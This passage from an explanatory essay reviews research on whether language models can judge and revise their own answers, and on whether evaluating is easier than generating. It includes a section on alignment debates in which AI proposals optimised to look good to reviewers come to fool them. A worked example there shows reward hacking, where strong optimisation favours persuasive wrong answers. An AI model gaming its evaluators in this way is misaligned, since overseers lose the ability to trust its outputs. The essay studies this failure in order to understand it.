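| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |

GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K answers right at first and 183 after revising. Since the total fell by 8 and there were only 9 errors to repair, Reitich worked out that GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers. When the labels were used to protect its right answers, it repaired 4 of the 9 errors.

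Part of the damage may come from the request itself. One of the prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. When Huang and colleagues used more neutral wording, asking GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. Zhang later compared five instructions across 11 models on BoolQ, keeping the first answers the same. Average accuracy fell with all five. The neutral instruction did the least harm, and pushing the model harder to switch spoiled more answers than it repaired.

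Huang and colleagues also objected that the first prompt in earlier studies was sometimes worse than it needed to be. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text using every concept in a list, but the first prompt didn't clearly say to use them all. Once Huang and colleagues added this instruction, the first answers covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision reduced that to 75.1%. Their other objection was to the number of responses some methods needed. When several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a plain majority vote among nine responses reached 88.2%.

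A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature and found no case in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training, and on a few tasks that suited it unusually well.

Self-correction has succeeded more often in more recent experiments. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The clearest gains were on satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. A model can check a proposed solution clause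 by clause, so it has a good reason to keep a right answer. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

A model can improve its score by revising its answers even if it can't tell which ones are wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, although it made 63% of its right answers wrong and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had so few right answers to lose.

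Stronger models corrected few of their answers when revising, and introduced few errors. Gemini 3 Pro initially got 84.0% of the multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard right. Revision corrected 4.0% of all its answers and turned 2.9% from right to wrong. On the open-ended questions, its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer, which would leave fewer errors for a second pass to fix.

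Zhang's larger experiment is less favourable. Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of open model and test. Accuracy fell most often on BoolQ (20 of 28) and less often on GSM8K (10 of 28) and a test of causal reasoning (9 of 26). On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. However, about half of its reasoning ran into a length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit.

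Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only when the classifier recommended it raised accuracy to 86.0%. Other classifiers recommended too few revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 56.1% to 83.7% on the causal test by revising everything, but revising only when its classifier recommended it gave none of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that every classifier was tested on separate data.

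The general claim that today's models "cannot self-correct" is therefore too strong. But asking a model to reconsider an answer is still risky when its answers are usually right and it has no reliable way to check them.

### Training a model to revise

Training can change both the repair rate and the spoil rate. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first collected cases in which Gemini 1.5 Flash had changed a wrong answer to a right one, and trained the model to imitate them. This made revision worse, perhaps because the examples included no right answers left unchanged. Adding some nearly stopped the spoiling, but the model also repaired less. Their own method, SCoRe, did better. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all problems.

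| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful repairs and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of first and second answers. Training on current errors matters because a model trained on a fixed collection of old errors got better at repairing those but worse at repairing new ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, however, the model can earn a high reward by giving its best first answer and then repeating it, so it never learns to revise.

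SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first rewards right second answers while penalising the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The model then has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus,

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer).

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a revision that corrects a wrong answer earns an extra α, one that makes a right answer wrong loses α, and one that doesn't change whether the answer is right earns no bonus.

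On MATH, the effect of revision went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from the model learning to spoil fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. On programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved more at repairing wrong answers, with repairs rising from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems and spoiled answers falling from 4.9% to 3.0%. Frequent correction is not a good goal in itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods with high rates of self-correction had lower final accuracy than methods that corrected less.

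The SCoRe results also address the objection about compute. With a budget of 32 solutions per MATH problem, a majority vote among independent answers added 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions and revising each one once added 10.5. Kumar and colleagues needed the correct answers to train the model, though it did not have them during the test. Its ability to judge when to revise therefore came partly from those answers.

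Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on critiques of its own answers. They kept only critiques whose result matched an answer key. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers and for reflections that GPT-4o rated highly. To test revision, they gave the model initial answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Seven of those answers were right.

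Before training, the model's revisions corrected one wrong answer and made two right answers wrong. After training on critiques, they corrected four and made one wrong. After reinforcement learning, they corrected nine and made one wrong, leaving 15 of the 30 answers right.

This is a large improvement, but it is little evidence of whether a model should revise its own work, because the first answers came from a different and weaker model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The fully trained model was right 63.1% of the time on average when it solved the same problems from scratch, compared with 50% when it revised the weaker model's answers, so the program would probably have done better by discarding all 30 first answers.

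## Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

Much of the optimism about self-improvement comes from an argument with three steps:

1. For many tasks, checking an answer takes less work than finding one.
2. So a model can be better at judging answers than at producing them.
3. That advantage is enough for the model to improve by using its own judgements.

The last step depends on what "better" means. Filtering needs only a judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, while revision can require much more. Neither requires checking to be easy, but easy checking could be a reason to expect useful judgements.

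Even if checking an answer takes less work than producing it, a model won't necessarily make fewer mistakes when checking. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its reasoning steps, and that solving a problem takes 100 steps while checking the answer takes 10. If the steps are equally difficult and the model actually carries out the check, it will get through the solution without an error 37% of the time and through the check 90% of the time. A model that skims the answer and approves it because it looks familiar loses this advantage. We therefore need experiments to find out how well models judge, even on puzzles like sudoku, where a short check exists.

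### Tasks that are easy to check

Checking a completed sudoku means confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. Solving it can mean trying many digits and undoing the ones that lead to a contradiction. Factoring is similar. One way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The 24th division gives 89 × 97, and checking that answer takes one multiplication. For well-chosen numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply the factors almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

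NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and so are quick to check but not quick to solve, but nobody has proved this.

Jason Wei (2025), an AI researcher, builds on this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five helpful properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions are easy to rank by how good they are. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, works on problems with all five, such as finding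 the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size.

Wei also gives examples where checking an answer is about as hard as producing one, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

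His main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has since solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without most of the five properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few tasks that could count against the law. Many of his easy checks also depend on preparation, such as an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a program, which gives the judge information that the generator lacks. The law is therefore more convincing for training with outside checks than for training that relies only on the model's own judgement.

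In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, argues more broadly that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play in it, buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. Leike hoped that AI could do much of the work of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while people evaluated the results.

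His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the share that NeurIPS accepts, they would agree 62.5% of the time. The real committees did better than that, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right, since both could accept the same bad paper.

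### The halting objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the intuition comes from looking at the wrong sample of problems. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the examples support only the weaker claim that checking is easier than finding *among problems that are easy to check*. They don't show how common such problems are.

His counterexample uses computer programs. A program halts if it eventually stops. Writing one that halts is trivial, since it can print a word and stop. But no program can take any other program as input and always decide correctly whether it halts. Even a short program can be difficult to judge. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have not proved whether it ever stops.

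Everyday examples may also exaggerate how much easier judging is than producing. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake. People may also prefer to delegate work they can check, which would make checkable work look more typical than it is. Checking is hard when a claim covers every possible case, such as "this software has no security flaw", and harder when somebody has tried to hide a flaw.

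One reply is that a judge doesn't have to decide every case. If someone needs a pile of sand more than six inches high, and the first pile is too close to six inches to judge without a precise instrument, they can ask for another, since a twelve-inch pile is easy to make. Likewise, a judge of programs could accept only those without loops or recursion, which are certain to halt, and reject the rest. It would reject countless good programs, but its false-positive rate would be zero. That would make it an excellent judge for filtering, provided the generator can do the job with a program simple enough to pass.

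That proviso matters because some jobs need complicated programs. In those cases, the judge can ask for a proof that the program halts and check the proof. This makes judging easy again by giving the generator more work. This approach fails if the generator can't find a proof.

A similar reply applies to security. Confirming that a program has no flaws may be harder than writing a secure one, but confirming a particular flaw is often simple, because someone can demonstrate an attack. AI systems could therefore search for flaws while people check the ones they report. But fixing every reported flaw does not show that none remain. When a judge filters answers, the serious mistake is accepting a bad one, and to avoid that, it may have to rule out every flaw.

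The two sides also disagree about what a lack of known counterexamples means. One side argues that if some flaws are so subtle that people can't recognise them even when someone points them out, we would know of few examples however common they were. The other side replies that we can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, especially in areas such as software, where the truth can come out later. This reply seems to apply better to flaws that methodical testing can find than to those that never cause a visible failure.

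Another reply is that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A long mathematical proof may be very hard to check and harder still to discover. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, holds something closer to the stronger view that checking is generally easy. A commenter on that post rejects the description as not "accurate at all". Examples of difficult checking refute the claim that checking is easy, but they refute the weaker claim only if producing a good answer would have been no harder.

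### When answers are made to please the judge

In the post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposes building AI that helps with alignment research. A critic objects in the discussion under the post that if developers optimise an AI's proposals to look promising to human reviewers, they also encourage proposals that fool the reviewers. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The critic says that evaluation is no easier than generation in such cases.

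A defender of evaluation argues that whether judging an answer is easier than producing one depends on the subject. In mathematics and physics, recognising a good idea is far easier than having it, while in other subjects everything depends on complicated judgements. A critic replies that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because they have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment research lacks. The defender responds that even good definitions are easier to recognise than to invent. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes the related argument that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

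The critic also makes a counting argument. Some possible ten-page documents would look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, but only a tiny fraction of those would be good, because being good is an additional and demanding requirement. Another commenter illustrates this by supposing that 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct. A proposal drawn at random from the promising ones would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. More time would help the reviewer, perhaps reducing the number of promising proposals from 2^250 after a day's thought to 2^150 after five years, but correct ones would still be extremely rare among them.

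The defender objects that the same count would apply to proposals written by people, who do sometimes write good ones. The critic answers that people can inspect the reasoning behind their own proposals, so they have more evidence than the finished text. The defender's main objection is that the argument makes a reviewer's skill irrelevant until the reviewer is almost perfect, which "seems obviously wrong". The exchange ends with the critic agreeing that this is the crux.

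The reinforcement learning formula from the first section can show where each of them is right. It weights each answer by exp(s/β), where s is the judge's score, so a smaller β means the score is optimised more strongly. Suppose that half of a generator's answers to a question are right and score 1, 49% are plainly wrong and score 0, and the last 1% are wrong but so persuasive that they score 1.2.

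| Optimisation | Right | Persuasive but wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 72% | 2% |
| β = 0.2 | 94% | 5% |
| β = 0.05 | 48% | 52% |
| β = 0.03 | 6% | 94% |

The judge and its scores are the same in every row. Right answers score far higher than wrong ones on average, so mild optimisation helps a great deal. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, so it mostly selects the persuasive ones. This is reward hacking, in which the model gains reward through the judge's errors. The critic is right that a judge can be useful at first and harmful later.

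But the result also depends on how the judge scores persuasive wrong answers relative to right ones, and on how often the generator writes each kind. If both scored 1, accuracy would never fall below 50% and would approach 98%, because the generator started with 50 right answers for every persuasive wrong one. The counting argument overlooks the generator's starting ratio because it counts possible proposals, not how often a particular generator writes them. On a hard question, the generator might start with a thousand persuasive wrong answers for every right one. Then it would be right only about once in a thousand times, even with equal scores.

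A better judge can help in either case by giving the persuasive answers lower scores. One commenter in the discussion adds that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because an AI can always write more. That agrees with the arithmetic of filtering, but it is still hard to find a judge strict enough to reject proposals that an AI has optimised to pass.

### Why no judge can be right about every improvement

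Like the halting problem, the theorem from the first section limits what can be checked automatically, in this case whether a changed program is better than the old one. Self-improvement depends on this decision, and Moser and colleagues use the word "certifier" for an automatic check that makes it. Their theorem shows that no certifier can be both "sound", approving only real improvements, and "complete", approving all of them.

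Their proof needs only a very simple idea of improvement. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the current program output 0, so that its score is 0. Now suppose that somebody has a sound and complete certifier, and write a replacement that does the following:

1. It runs the certifier on the current program and on itself.
2. If the certifier approves the replacement, it outputs 0.
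3. If the certifier rejects the replacement, it outputs 1.

If the certifier approves the replacement, the replacement scores 0 and is no improvement. If the certifier rejects it, the replacement scores 1 and is an improvement. Either way the certifier is wrong, so no such certifier can exist. The replacement has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that it can.

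The result holds for any score that depends only on what a program does and that ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. It assumes that the certifier is a program that always finishes, that agents can be any programs, including ones that run for ever or run the certifier, and that the certifier must be right about every pair of agents. The last assumption matters most. Moser and colleagues show that allowing random choices doesn't help, even if the certifier only has to be right with a probability of at least two thirds on each pair. So the theorem rules out even a fairly reliable certifier if it must be that reliable on every possible pair. A certifier can still be nearly always right on the pairs it is actually given.

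Hiding the certifier's code doesn't remove the limit either. It only makes it harder to construct the program that defeats the certifier. The theorem doesn't cover human judgement, because Moser and colleagues don't treat a person as a program that always finishes, but this isn't evidence that people judge reliably.

A certifier can still be sound if it gives up completeness. It could trivially do this by rejecting everything, but a more useful certifier approves a change only when it comes with a proof of improvement that the certifier can check. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after it has found a proof that the rewrite will help. Each approved change is then a real improvement, at least by the score used in the proof, so a series of changes can't make the system worse by that score. But such a certifier misses infinitely many improvements.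 Confirming an improvement may require proving that the old program would never output 1, and for any fixed set of proof rules, some true facts of this kind can't be proved. In the terms used for filtering, the false-positive rate is zero and the true-positive rate may be very low.

The other way to avoid the problem is to judge less. Moser and colleagues show that a program can find an improvement whenever one exists if it examines a fixed number of proposals and tests each for a fixed number of steps. The self-referential replacement no longer works, because it can't run the whole search and still finish within its own time limit. But the guarantee now covers only the score within that limit. In one of their constructions, a system starts by solving ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After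 five updates the system scores 5, but it can now solve only five of the ten tasks, even with unlimited time. Testing again with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### Verdicts, critiques and solutions

"Judging" covers tasks of different difficulty. A verdict needs only one bit of output, while a critique must locate a flaw. Both are sometimes easier than producing a solution, which must avoid every flaw. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, only 36% of its solutions will be free of errors. A judge can reject any of the others by finding one bad step.

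Accepting a 20-step solution is harder than rejecting one, because the judge must approve every step. Even if it wrongly rejects only 1% of good steps, it will reject 18% of perfect solutions. The length of an answer is also a poor guide to how much work it takes to produce. Whether a program halts is a one-bit answer, but no algorithm can give it correctly for every program.

| Task | Verdict on a proposed answer | Critique of a wrong answer | Solution |
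|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 8,633 | Multiply the proposed factors | Give their actual product | Search for the factors |
| Add two 900-digit numbers | Repeat the addition | Repeat it as far as the first wrong digit | Do the addition |
| Write secure software | Rule out every flaw | Demonstrate one attack | Avoid every flaw |

A critic can quickly show that 83 × 103 is not a factorization of 8,633 by multiplying the numbers to get 8,549. But this gives the generator almost no help in finding the correct factors, 89 and 97. A critique can be correct and specific without making the right answer much easier to find, which may help explain the low repair rates in some revision experiments.

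Finding the flaw can be as hard as solving the problem. Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were, 2^8,632 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,633. The remainder is actually 7,020, so the claim is false. A computer can run this test quickly even on very large numbers, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. A critic who has to name one must factor the number, which is much harder. Leike discusses a debate about prime numbers that has this problem, and suggests that people could accept the test as evidence once someone had explained how it works. The test is enough to reject the claim, but not enough for a generator that needs the factors.

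Critique also takes more work when an answer comes without its reasoning. In the bakery example, a critic who sees the working can go straight to the error, 17 × 4 = 58, but one who sees only the number 398 has to calculate 17 × 24 to find out what is wrong. When the flaw is an omission, no line is faulty, so the critic has to know what a complete answer would contain.

Judging an answer can be harder than producing one if its flaws are deliberately hidden. Leike gives the example of code that may contain an attack, so nobody can safely run it before reviewing it. He suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

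## How well do language models judge their own answers?

A judging test is easy if its wrong answers are absurd. A model that rejects an absurd answer to an arithmetic problem may still accept a plausible wrong one, which is a mistake it could have made itself. The most useful experiments therefore have a model judge its own answers and check whether the ones it prefers are better than its average answer.

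### Verdicts and critiques in 2022

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They also used human examples to train the models to decide whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique of it. Each model learned all these tasks together, so any knowledge available to it when writing a summary should also have been available when judging one.

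Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to judge its summaries with its ability to critique them by measuring how much each ability improved on the average quality of a single summary. In the first test, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it considered less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people rated how serious the flaws were, and the summary with the less serious flaws was chosen. Both summaries answered the same question, so a model couldn't do well merely by recognising easy questions.

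Selecting answers by the model's verdicts and selecting them by its critiques both beat the baseline on every task the models could do at all. On summaries, selecting by verdict worked better than selecting by critique, and the difference was about as large in the strongest models as in the weakest. The models may have noticed flaws that they failed to put into words. Saunders and colleagues also suggest a more mundane explanation: a model might recognise the writing style of one of the people who supplied the examples and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws.

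On six-digit addition and a reading test, selecting answers using critiques worked better than using verdicts. However, the comparison favored critiques, because a program with the right answers discarded invalid critiques, while nothing corrected wrong verdicts.

Better models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People judged fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be free of flaws, compared with over 30% of the best models'. Even so, the larger models were better at criticising their own flawed summaries than the smaller models were at criticising theirs. This is encouraging, but the models had learned to judge by training on many critiques written by people. The people who rated the summaries also missed many flaws, and found about 50% more when they could read a model's critiques.

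### Choosing the best of several answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested 14 models without training them to judge. Each model answered a question several times, then read its answers together and picked the one it judged best. Jiang and colleagues compared the chosen answer's score with a random one's, which measures the generation-verification gap for a judge that makes a single choice. They used grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench). The table gives some of the results for mathematics and trivia.

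| Model | GSM8K, random answer | GSM8K, chosen answer | TriviaQA, random answer | TriviaQA, chosen answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2% | 8.6% | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3% | 76.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6% | 94.3% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Jiang and colleagues base their negative conclusion on finding no statistically significant improvement in 54 of 56 tests. But this doesn't prove that judging adds nothing, and the averages obscure large differences between models. On TriviaQA, choosing lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point because LLaMA-2 7B lost 16.9 points. The other 13 models gained an average of 0.2 points. The strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo, gained a little on nearly every task.

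GPT-4-turbo was already right 93.6% of the time on GSM8K, so it could gain at most 6.4 points, and less if it got some questions wrong every time.

Jiang and colleagues then made the choice easier by replacing the wrong answers on TriviaQA with right answers to other questions, and by multiplying or dividing the wrong answers on GSM8K by 100. Every model they tested on GSM8K chose better than before, and on TriviaQA the chosen answers were far better than random ones. So the models could choose between answers but had trouble recognising their own mistakes.

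Better prompts did little to help. Giving LLaMA-2 Chat models two or three times as many examples of judging, or examples with written reasoning, left the gap small or negative. Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gained between 4 and 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Most language models learn by predicting the next word, but these two learned partly by filling in missing stretches of text. Jiang and colleagues think this difference could matter, but caution that the two models' training data also differed.

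### Model size and type of task

Song and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the end of 2024, using base models from seven families. Base models are trained to predict text but have no further training to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

On mathematics, very small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and the older Llama-2 7B gained nothing with nearly every method of judging. Medium and large models always gained when they wrote out their reasoning before judging. When they also gave a score out of ten, their gain as a share of the possible improvement (the relative gap) grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Song and colleagues conjecture that each doubling of computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap, and that this amount differs between model families.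 The gain itself (the absolute gap) did not follow this trend, probably because better models have fewer errors to remove.

The models scored generously, and each gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. The scores could still be useful for filtering, which depends only on whether right answers score higher than wrong ones.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues varied the generator and the judge separately. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator, presumably because the stronger generator's errors were harder to detect. Both effects occur when a model judges itself, so a better model won't necessarily gain more from its own judgement.

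The type of task also mattered. Song and colleagues used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, and 288 sudoku puzzles, each with a 4-by-4 grid and one solution. The table shows the results for Qwen-2, with the gap in percentage points.

| Qwen-2 model | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
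| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The gap on factual questions stayed below one point at every model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that judging an answer requires the same fact as producing it, and that a model either learned the fact in training or did not.

The sudoku result is more surprising because checking a 4-by-4 grid is simple, yet only the largest models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, gained much from it. Judging its own answers raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models rarely solved a puzzle, so they had few right answers to pick out, but that can't fully explain the difference. If the 7B model had been equally accurate on every puzzle, a judge four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one would have raised its accuracy from about 2% to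 8%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen people check mathematics, but not sudoku, during training, and couldn't reason well enough to work out how to check a sudoku.

### Models that check while they solve

Lu and colleagues studied 37 newer models, including some that write long reasoning before they answer, on nine benchmarks. In the main comparison, 21 models judged their own answers and those of other models, both from the same family and from other families. Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy.

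The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. They accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers.

This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from their own judgement. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may already check their work while they solve a problem, so a separate check afterwards finds little new. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's. The rate was 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families, which gained more from judging themselves.

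The hypothesis is plausible, and Stav and colleagues proposed something similar to explain why strong models gain little from revising their answers. But the evidence comes from only four model families, which differ in many other ways. The word "wait" in a solution also doesn't show that the model caught an error. A better test would be to prevent a model from checking its work while it solves a problem, and measure whether judging the answer afterwards helps more.

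The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues found their trend in the relative gap but not in the absolute gap, while verifier gain is an absolute measure. A strong model could remove a growing share of its errors and still gain few points, because it makes few errors to begin with.

Strong models may have done better at judging other families partly because they had easier work to judge. For each judge, Lu and colleagues averaged the results over all the generators from other families, some of which were much weaker than the judge. A weak generator leaves more errors to remove, and they are usually easier to spot. A fairer comparison would give the same answers to the model that wrote them and to an equally capable model from another family.

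Lu and colleagues also measured how closely the solutions of 12 models resembled each other. The more a generator's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. When the judge and generator came from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This suggests that judges have trouble with errors that look like their own, but it isn't conclusive, because similar models may also be similar in ability.

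Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after training in reasoning. The training made the models better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families. But when they judged their own answers, they accepted more wrong ones and gained less.

As in the earlier study, results depended on the task. Verifier gains were largest on mathematics, sudoku and satisfiability puzzles, and smaller on questions that required general or scientific knowledge. Gains were also small on matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking it. However, Freivalds' algorithm is such a shortcut. It multiplies the matrices by a random vector, which is much faster than repeating the full multiplication when the matrices are large, and a few repetitions will almost certainly expose an error. This would help only if the model had learned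 the method and applied it.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can often recognise facts they can't recall, although the near-zero gap on Natural Questions suggests otherwise. The researchers trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 made-up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. During training, they tested whether each model could give the answer when asked, and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

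All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. With more training, most of them became as good at producing the facts as at recognising them. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the original answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts partway through training, replacing an old answer with a new one. The models then produced only the new answer but still accepted both. Such a model could be a poor judge of anything that has changed, because it would approve outdated answers.

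Commercial models showed a similar gap. For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If a judge with these rates filtered a set of answers of which half were right, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right.

However, the wrong scores in this test were altered versions of the right ones, and a model's own wrong guesses may be harder for it to reject. An experiment by Davidson and colleagues gives some support for this. They asked models whether a song had held a certain position in the American music charts in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

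This may explain how both studies can be right. A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall, so its judgement is useful when somebody else supplies the answer. When the model supplies the answers itself, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, it may never produce the right one, and its wrong answers are the ones it finds most plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether their models could improve by choosing among their own answers.

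One proposed measure subtracts the generator's accuracy from the judge's share of correct verdicts. As described earlier, this rewards judges that reject almost everything. When other people supply the answers, the same proposal avoids this problem by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict.

Telling the models to reason for longer did not close the gap on facts. It hardly changed their accuracy at producing facts or their overall accuracy at judging them, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong.

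### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

A majority vote shows why shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of three judges gives the right verdict 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three judges are right (0.6³ = 21.6%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), so it is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 judges had the same mistaken beliefs, they would be wrong about the same answers, and the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

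Voting can also reduce accuracy. Suppose half of the answers are straightforward, and each judge is right about them 80% of the time. The other half are deceptive, and each judge is right about them only 40% of the time. Overall, a single judge is right 60% of the time, and a vote among three judges is right 62.4% of the time. But a vote among 101 judges is right only about 51% of the time, because it is almost always right about the straightforward answers and almost always wrong about the deceptive ones.

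A model that judges its own answers can have the same problem. In the bakery example, the mistake in 17 × 4 was a slip, and a second reading has a fair chance of catching it. Now suppose a customer orders 17 baker's dozens, and the model treats a baker's dozen as 12 instead of 13. It answers 204 instead of 221. When it rereads the solution, it finds no error, because the arithmetic is correct and it still treats a baker's dozen as 12.

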